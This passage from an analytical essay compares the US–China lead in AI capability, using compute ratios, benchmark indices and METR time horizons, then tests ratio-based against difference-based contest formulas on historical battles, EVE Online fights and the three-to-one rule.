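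These ratios seem to imply a much longer lead than seven months. The computing power used to train leading models has grown about fivefold a year, so a ninefold advantage equals more than 16 months of growth. The reason the capability lead is shorter is that methods improve too. If two developers have equally good methods and one trains with nine times as much computing power, then

lead in months = 12 × ln(9) / ln(yearly growth in effective compute)

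| What grows | Growth per year | Lead equal to a ninefold ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute alone | 5 times | 16 months |
| Training compute and methods, with methods improving tenfold a year | 50 times | 7 months |

Epoch AI's best guess is tenfold, with a range from twofold, which would give a lead of about 11 months, to fiftyfold, which would give about 5. When methods improve quickly, a follower with too few chips can make up for it by waiting a fairly short time for better methods, if it learns of them.

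The close match with the measured lag of about seven months is partly luck. The calculation assumes that each country puts the same share of its computing power into its largest training run, and the figures for individual models suggest otherwise. In July 2025 the American company xAI released Grok 4, and about two weeks later the Chinese company Alibaba released a new version of its Qwen3 model. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took about 100 times as much computation as training the new Qwen3, but Grok 4 scored only 2 points higher on the index. In August OpenAI released GPT-5, which scored higher than Grok 4 with an estimated eighth of its training computation. The estimates for Grok 4 and GPT-5 are speculative, but they would have to be wrong by a very large factor for training computation alone to explain the scores.

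Anthropic's account of its own models supports this. Kaplan, its chief science officer, writes that better algorithms have accounted for most of the recent growth in capability. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, and outside estimates have usually been too high. Kaplan still describes computing power as perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Developers need it to run the experiments that lead to better methods, so an advantage in chips may lead to faster discovery instead of larger training runs.

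A third explanation is copying. House Homeland Security Committee (2026) investigators said Chinese open-weight models had "near-frontier performance" but concluded that much of the apparent progress relies on capabilities extracted from American models. If so, the present lag is weak evidence of how quickly Chinese developers could advance alone. As in Gan's model, they would need longer than the measured lag to catch up if American companies stopped releasing models or found a way to prevent copying.

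A country with more chips can also run more copies of a finished model. If two countries had equally good and equally efficient models, the one with nine times the chips could do nine times the work. Chinese developers may offset part of their disadvantage in chips with cheaper models. UK AISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28 per task and Anthropic's Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 on cybersecurity tasks that both models always solved. But CAISI found that DeepSeek's model cost between 53 percent less and 41 percent more than GPT-5.4 mini, a cheaper American model of similar capability, depending on the test. Prices also include each company's profit or loss, so they are only a rough guide to how much computing power a model uses.

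### Whether a month is worth more than it was

There is fairly good evidence that progress has sped up, so a lead of the same number of months now means a larger gap in capability than it used to. Epoch AI fitted two straight lines to the scores of record-setting models from December 2021 to December 2025 and found that the pace changed around April 2024. The best score rose by 8.3 points a year before then and by 15.5 points a year afterwards. The size of the speed-up is quite uncertain, because the analysis rests on 17 models, and it could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3.1 times. Epoch AI also did not test whether a smooth curve would fit just as well, so the pace may have risen gradually rather than all at once.

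The research organization METR measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is usually the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it estimates how long each task takes a human expert, then fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from that length. METR first estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months. Its revised data from early 2026 put the doubling time since 2024 at about four months.

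| Measure of progress | Earlier pace | What seven months were worth | Later pace | What seven months are worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's index | 8.3 points a year | 5 points | 15.5 points a year | 9 points |
| METR's time horizon | Doubling every 7 months | 2 times the task length | Doubling every 4 months | 3.4 times the task length |

Time horizons are measured in minutes, which have a true zero, so all three measures of a lead make sense for them. In November 2025, Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, had a time horizon of 54 minutes and OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had one of 162 minutes, a ratio of 3 and a gap of 108 minutes. OpenAI's models had gone from 39 minutes in December 2024 to 91 minutes in April 2025, passing 54 minutes between those dates, so Kimi K2 Thinking was seven to eleven months behind. Both horizons are very uncertain, with plausible ranges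 of 25 to 98 minutes for Kimi K2 Thinking and 75 to 348 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

The growth rate of time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long tasks take people. Doubling times changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. An error that multiplied every model's horizon by the same factor would change the gap in minutes but not the ratio or the time lead. The doubling time could also be wrong if the people METR timed on harder tasks were more skilled, a possible bias that remains untested.

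Progress may have sped up again since then. METR examined Anthropic's research from the inside in the autumn of 2026 and found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (range roughly 1.3 to 3 times), according to Mowshowitz's (2026) summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. AI's own contribution to AI research probably caused most of the increase. Feedback of this kind produced nearly all the extreme outcomes in Sytsma's simulations. If the doubling time for task length had fallen from four months to two, a seven-month lead would correspond to a ratio of 11.

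Most of the evidence behind METR's finding is not public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because it could help other developers speed up. METR also notes that much of this evidence has more than one plausible interpretation. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

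Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, raises a more basic objection to every claim that a month is worth more. The paper argues that no existing scale of AI capability has equal units, so nobody can know whether a step from 140 to 150 on an index is as large as a step from 150 to 160. If so, the finding that progress nearly doubled in speed might reflect the index rather than the models. One reply is that units can be equal in a limited but useful sense. On CAISI's scale, a given number of points always means the same change in the odds of solving a task, and on METR's, a doubling always means tasks that take people twice as long. But equal steps on either scale may not add equally to a country's power, which is what matters for a decisive advantage.

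If the scales are roughly right, the gap between the countries widened during 2025. In January, DeepSeek's R1 was 3 points behind the best American model on Epoch AI's index. By December, the best Chinese model was almost 9 points behind. News coverage in 2026 still often described the gap as closing, as in ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). New Chinese models sometimes shortened the lag in months, but each month now represented more progress than two years earlier.

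### Unreleased models, fielded systems and power

All these lags compare models that developers have released or made available to testers. Developers may use a model internally for some time before that, so

lead in finished models = lag between releases + leader's delay before release − follower's delay before release

If American companies kept their best models private for four months before release and Chinese companies kept theirs private for one, a measured lag of seven months would mean an actual lead of ten. Epoch AI says such delays are one reason its figures may understate the gap. Outsiders cannot correct for the delays without information from the companies. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers publish some of this information, including how much of their research AI systems perform and how they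 divide their computing power among different uses. These figures would help most if AI research were speeding up inside the companies, because the unreleased part of the lead would then be the most valuable.

The tests also do not measure how many copies of a model each side runs, or whether its army, companies and government use the model. If the leading side's military is slow to adopt its models, that could cancel a seven-month lead or put that side behind.

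These results also do not measure power. UK AISI's simulated computer networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm, and mathematics problems do not change while a model works on them. A rival would respond to an attack, so odds of 14 to one on test tasks are not the odds of winning a conflict.

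## Whether ratios or differences predict who wins real contests

Records of battles and games show who won, so they are more direct evidence about power than scores on AI tests. Economists have used these records to compare Tullock's formula, in which the odds of winning depend on the ratio of the two sides' resources, with Hirshleifer's, in which they depend on the difference.

### What each formula assumes

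In 1996 the economist Stergios Skaperdas worked out which assumptions, or *axioms*, lead to each formula. Hwang (2009), in *Three Essays on Conflict and Cooperation*, lists the five that both formulas share. In plain words, they are:

1. Each player's chance of winning is between 0 and 1, and the chances add up to 1.
2. A player's chance rises with its own resources and falls as a rival's resources rise.
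3. Only resources matter, so two players who swapped resources would also swap chances.
4. If some players leave the contest, those who remain keep the same odds against one another.
5. The odds between two players do not depend on the resources of anyone outside their contest.

Together these axioms imply that

p<sub>1</sub> / p<sub>2</sub> = f(C<sub>1</sub>) / f(C<sub>2</sub>)

where f is some function that rises with resources. One more axiom determines which function it is.

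If multiplying both sides' resources by the same factor never changes the odds, then f(2)/f(1) must equal f(4)/f(2) and f(8)/f(4), so every doubling of resources multiplies f by the same amount. Only powers, C<sup>m</sup>, behave this way for every factor, and they give Tullock's formula. If instead adding the same amount to both sides never changes the odds, then f(1)/f(0) must equal f(2)/f(1) and f(3)/f(2), so every extra unit multiplies f by the same amount. This makes f an exponential, e<sup>kC</sup>, which gives Hirshleifer's formula.

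The shared axioms are not always realistic. The third fails if one side holds the high ground. The fifth fails if Alder keeps half its forces at home while fighting Birch, in case a third company attacks. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya note in *Contest Functions* that some studies have found the fifth axiom to be false in many real contests.

They also describe how both formulas can follow from assumptions about luck. The odds of winning depend on the difference in strength if luck adds or subtracts an amount unrelated to an army's size, such as 500 soldiers who lose their way, and on the ratio if luck multiplies an army's strength, as when illness weakens a tenth of it. Each result also requires luck to follow a particular probability distribution.

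### One formula on two scales

Since C<sup>m</sup> equals e<sup>m ln C</sup>, Tullock's formula can be rewritten as

p<sub>1</sub> / p<sub>2</sub> = e<sup>m(ln C<sub>1</sub> − ln C<sub>2</sub>)</sup>

This is Hirshleifer's formula with ln C in place of C and m in place of k. If Alder completes 200 tasks a day and Birch 100, the logarithms are 5.30 and 4.61, a difference of 0.69. With m equal to 1, Alder's odds of winning are e<sup>0.69</sup>, or two to one. If both companies double their output, the logarithms become 5.99 and 5.30, and the difference is still 0.69.

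The dispute between ratios and differences is therefore partly about which quantity counts as capability. Hwang argues that nobody knows the right unit for fighting effort in war, so choosing a formula may amount to choosing how to transform the observable quantities. *An axiomatization of difference-form contest success functions* (2016) even describes a family of difference formulas that can be unaffected by a change of scale, because they compare "effective" efforts.

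Whether ratios or differences predict who wins has a definite answer only for things people can count, such as soldiers. For soldiers, the question is whether an army of 20,000 has the same chance against 10,000 as an army of 2,000 has against 1,000.

### Seventeenth-century battles

To test the two formulas against each other, Hwang built a family that contains both:

p<sub>1</sub> / p<sub>2</sub> = exp[k(C<sub>1</sub><sup>1−ρ</sup> − C<sub>2</sub><sup>1−ρ</sup>) / (1 − ρ)]

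If ρ is 0, this is Hirshleifer's formula. As ρ approaches 1, it becomes Tullock's, with k in place of m. The value of ρ determines how many soldiers a side must add to keep its odds when its enemy grows. If an army is twice the size of its enemy and the enemy adds one soldier, the larger army must add 2<sup>ρ</sup> soldiers, which is one under the difference formula and two under the ratio formula.

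Hwang fitted the formulas to 315 battles in seventeenth-century Europe, using the number of soldiers on each side and allowing for differences between armies and between wars.

| | Difference formula | Ratio formula | Combined family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate | k = 0.0000198 per soldier | m = 0.70 | ρ = 1.13 |
| Standard error | 0.0000093 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| Share of results predicted correctly | 65.4% | 67.6% | 67.3% |
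| Log-likelihood | −200.8 | −188.2 | −188.1 |

The log-likelihood is the logarithm of the probability that a fitted formula gives to the actual results, so higher is better. The ratio formula's log-likelihood is higher by 12.6, which means it gave those results about 300,000 times the probability that the difference formula did. The 95 percent range for ρ is roughly 0.7 to 1.5, which includes the ratio formula's value of 1 and is far from the difference formula's value of 0.

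In seventeenth-century battles, the ratio of soldiers predicted the winner better than the difference did, but the ratio formula got only seven more results right out of 315. The two formulas' predictions differ mainly for battles of unusual size. Between armies of equal quality, the fitted difference formula gives 5,000 soldiers a 51 percent chance of beating 2,500, and 100,000 soldiers a 73 percent chance of beating 50,000. The ratio formula gives 62 percent in both cases. Hwang calls the conclusion tentative because the wars of that century may not have been typical.

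Hwang also fitted the ratio formula to 188 engagements from the Second World War and found a much higher exponent of 3.42, with a standard error of 0.68. With that exponent, a side with twice its enemy's strength wins 91 percent of the time. A 99 percent chance of winning requires a ratio of only 3.8, compared with nearly 700 in the seventeenth century.

Superiority may have become more decisive, or the later data may measure strength better. They give the ratio of the two sides' *combat power*, an estimate of fighting strength, instead of counting soldiers. Because they give only ratios, researchers can't use them to test the difference formula. *Technology of military conflict, military spending, and war* (Hwang 2012), the published version of this work, uses the estimates to study how much countries spend on arms and when they prefer to settle.

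Jia and Skaperdas are pessimistic about comparing such formulas, and cite a survey that concluded the comparison would take an unrealistic amount of data. However, the studies they cite mostly compare Hirshleifer's formula with the *probit*, in which luck follows the normal bell curve, and those two give almost the same predictions. Formulas that use the ratio of soldiers are easier to tell apart from those that use the difference, because battles vary so much in size.

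A more serious problem is that the course of a battle can affect how many soldiers take part. An army that is winning easily may hold back its reserves, and one that is losing badly may stop sending reinforcements. In a study of professional basketball, the economist Hao Jia dealt with the same problem by discarding games in which one team led by at least 20 points after three quarters, since coaches then often rest their best players. The probit fitted the remaining games best, which favours differences. But basketball teams are about the same size, so we can learn little from these games about whether a given difference matters as much in a large contest as in a small one.

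### Battles in EVE Online

Online games offer far more contests than military history does, and their software records exactly what each side brought to a fight. In EVE Online, players fly spaceships in a shared universe, where they trade, build and fight over territory. In their preliminary draft *Comparing Contest Success Functions*, Massoni, Mildenberger and Pietri explain how to reconstruct battles from the records of about 390,000 players in January 2011.

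They start from the destruction of one ship by more than 30 attackers, then list every other ship that players destroyed nearby within a day. The battle stands out because players destroy several ships a minute for half an hour or an hour, with hours of quiet before and after. The records of who attacked whom divide the players into two sides, and the market value of each side's ships measures its resources. Players have good reason to take these fights seriously, since a destroyed ship is gone for good and may have taken many hours to earn.

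Mildenberger and Pietri (2018), in *How does size matter for military success?*, compared four formulas on 19,229 battles from that month. Two were Tullock's and Hirshleifer's, and a third was another formula based on the difference. The best was the fourth, which Beviá and Corchón (2015) proposed in *Relative difference contest success function*. It uses the *relative difference*:

(C<sub>1</sub> − C<sub>2</sub>) / (C<sub>1</sub> + C<sub>2</sub>)

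The relative difference depends only on the ratio, despite its name. It is one-third for both 200 against 100 and 2,000 against 1,000. If a side's chance of winning is one half plus half the relative difference, the result is exactly Tullock's formula with m equal to 1. Other versions give the side with more resources a better chance. For example, if the chance is one half plus the whole relative difference, a side with three times its enemy's resources is certain to win, which Tullock's formula never allows.

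The EVE Online result therefore counts against the view that a fixed difference in resources decides who wins, but it does not support Tullock's exact formula. This fits Skaperdas's analysis, in which the axiom about multiplying both sides' resources requires only that the ratio decide, and Tullock's formula also requires the other five axioms.

The definition of victory could distort such results. In the draft, the winner is the side that loses the smaller share of the value it brought, so Alder wins if the ratio of its losses to Birch's is smaller than the ratio of its forces to Birch's. Because the ratio of forces is part of the definition, it would help to predict the winner even if losses had nothing to do with either side's strength. Recording which side held the territory afterwards would avoid this problem.

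### The three-to-one rule

A traditional military rule holds that an attacker needs three times the defender's strength to win. In the 1980s, the rule became part of a debate about whether NATO could stop a Soviet invasion of western Europe. The Dupuy Institute's *The Great 3-1 Rule Debate* (2016) recounts the argument, which ran mainly in the journal *International Security*. The political scientist John Mearsheimer relied on the rule. The analyst Joshua Epstein criticized it, citing research on past battles by Trevor Dupuy, a retired colonel. Mearsheimer then questioned Dupuy's data, and Dupuy defended them in 1989, after which the editors ended the exchange.

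The debate raised the question of whether a fixed measure such as a force ratio can capture military power at all, or whether analysts have to model how a campaign unfolds. Epstein favoured modelling the campaign. An attacker with no overall advantage can still gather three times the defender's strength at one point, so even a true rule about single battles would not predict who wins the war.

According to a recent version of the rule, in a US Army manual, a defender has a 50 percent chance of success when the attacker has three times as many troops. Two articles from the Dupuy Institute compare this claim with historical records. *The U.S. Army Three-to-One Rule versus 243 Battles 1600-1900* (2019) covers the earlier period, and a companion article (2019) uses a database of 752 engagements from 1904 to 1991. The table combines their results, with the number of cases in brackets.

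| Attacker's strength divided by defender's | Attacker wins, 1600–1900 | Attacker wins, 1904–1991 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1 | 54% (81) | 42% (77) |
| 1 to 1.5 | 56% (71) | 55% (150) |
| 1.5 to 2 | 63% (38) | 59% (123) |
| 2 to 2.5 | 50% (16) | 71% (56) |
| 2.5 to 3 | 57% (7) | 83% (53) |
| 3 to 3.5 | 100% (5) | 69% (48) |
| 3.5 to 4 | 0% (2) | 77% (30) |
| 4 to 6 | 75% (4) | 65% (66) |
| More than 6 | 67% (6) | 95% (39) |

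The manual's version is wrong, since attackers in the twentieth century won more than half the time with hardly any superiority. But the table is also hard to reconcile with the view that the ratio of soldiers decides who wins. In the earlier period, outnumbered attackers did about as well as attackers with up to three times as many troops as the defender. In the later period, attackers with four to six times the defender's strength won less often than those with two and a half to three times. A formula in which more soldiers always help cannot produce that drop. Some of the drop may be chance, because anyone who looks for the largest drop in a table will usually find one.

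Commanders' choices probably explain much of the rest. A general with fewer soldiers attacks only if something else favours the attack, such as better troops or surprise, and one who faces a strong position gathers more soldiers first. So in the battles with low ratios the attacker had other advantages, and in some of those with high ratios the defender did. The Dupuy Institute suggests that the defenders were better trained and more experienced in the three battles from 1600 to 1900 in which attackers failed with 2.5 to 3.5 times as many soldiers.

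The Gulf War of 1991 is an extreme example. The two armies differed enormously in morale and performance, according to the Dupuy Institute's *Post-World War II Cases from the Division-level Database* (2019). Slightly outnumbered attackers won two of three engagements, while an Iraqi attack failed with about three times the defender's strength. In a less extreme case, from the Dupuy Institute's *Lessons of History*, American troops attacking Germans in Italy in 1943 and 1944 won 42 percent of the 26 engagements in which they had 1.2 to 1.5 times the German strength. Attackers with that advantage usually win more often, although 26 cases are too few to be sure of a real difference.

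Rotte and Schmidt (2002), in *On the Production of Victory*, estimated how much different factors affected who won battles from 1600 to 1973. According to Jia and Skaperdas's summary of the results, better leadership raised the attacker's chance of winning by 45 percentage points, higher morale by 27 and surprise by 14. Raising the force ratio by one, say from two to three, added only about 5 points, and better technology had no measurable effect.

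These figures probably exaggerate the importance of leadership and morale, because the historians who rated them knew who had won. Jia and Skaperdas cite a reply that such a bias would make nearly every rated factor look important, when only a few do. But leadership and morale are among the hardest factors to judge except by results, so hindsight could affect their ratings more than those of logistics or technology.

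A ratio that measured everything that makes an army strong could still decide who wins. The data refute only ratios that count soldiers and nothing else. The exponent m also determines how many soldiers an advantage in quality is worth. Suppose an army's skill triples its odds of winning. To make up for this, its enemy would need almost five times as many soldiers if m is 0.70, as in the seventeenth century, but only 1.4 times as many if m is 3.42.

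### From battles to AI-equipped states

Evidence from battles and games suggests that ratios predict the winner better than differences do once a fight has begun. Concluding from this which kind of lead in AI would be decisive requires several further inferences.

A modest ratio of forces may be far more decisive in a long war than estimates for single battles suggest, because a war can include many battles. With an exponent of 0.70, an army twice the size of its enemy wins 62 percent of battles. If two countries fought 21 independent battles at that ratio, the larger side would win most of them 87 percent of the time. A single battle would need an exponent of about 2.7 to give the same odds. The effect would be weaker if the same weakness or mistake affected many of the battles. A modest ratio could also be far more decisive across thousands of separate cyberattacks than in any one of them.

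Battle records also leave out contests that never became battles. The weaker side often gives in, stays away or hides, particularly when the other side is far stronger. *A Typology of Military Conflict Based on the Hirshleifer Contest* shows that a difference formula can lead to peace, submission, insurgency or war. A rival's submission without a fight would be the clearest sign of a decisive advantage, but it would not appear in Hwang's data. These data therefore cannot test Hirshleifer's argument that only the difference formula allows peace and one-sided surrender.

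The two sides in these contests usually had access to similar technology. In EVE Online, both sides buy ships on the same market, so the richer side can bring more or better ships, but not a kind of weapon that nobody else can obtain. Seventeenth-century armies also fought with broadly similar weapons. These contests show how much it helps to have more of the same thing. They are poor evidence about a developer whose systems can do something that its rival's systems cannot do or block, which is the situation that matters most on the threshold view.

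The losers also usually survived. A player who loses a ship in EVE Online can return with another. Most of the battles from 1600 to 1900 lasted no more than a day and settled only part of a war. A state facing conquest could retaliate with nuclear weapons, bring in allies or sabotage the leader's data centres. None of these responses depends only on the forces present at the start.

Analysts also have no agreed measure for AI-equipped states that corresponds to the number of soldiers. They could count chips, running copies of a model or the tasks those copies complete. The seventeenth-century exponent of 0.70 lies within the range from the board-game experiments, where the resource was computing power, but this may be a coincidence because soldiers and computing power have little in common.

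### Data that would discriminate better

Larger collections of ordinary battles would not solve these problems, because commanders would still have chosen when to fight. Following a study of sporting contests, Jia and colleagues recommend looking for data on contests with two sides, known stakes and few long-term effects, preferably between individuals instead of teams. The results also have to link the contestants, because if every member of one group beat every member of another, nobody could estimate how much stronger the first group was.

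These conditions make estimates more reliable, but they exclude coalitions, retaliation and long campaigns, which matter greatly for world domination. Historians could fill part of this gap by recording disputes that ended without a fight, along with the forces each side had available but did not use. They would also need to rate training and leadership from evidence that predates each battle.

The most informative data on ratios and differences would come from contests with the same ratio at very different scales. Researchers could create these by having AI agents attack and defend simulated computer networks, with each side's computing power assigned at random to remove the problem of commanders' choices. Suppose a side with 200 units of computing power wins 62 percent of contests against one with 100. For 2,000 units against 1,000, the ratio formula again predicts 62 percent, while the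 difference formula predicts 99 percent. Twenty contests at the larger scale would probably be enough to tell the formulas apart, because the ratio formula predicts about 12 wins and the difference formula predicts 19 or 20.

The same set-up could test the other views. Researchers could give the weaker side the leader's tools after a delay to see how much a time lead is worth, or withhold a single tool to look for a threshold. They could also let players surrender, form alliances or, when losing, destroy something the leader values. The results would still come from a simulation, but they would reflect the choices that battle records leave out.
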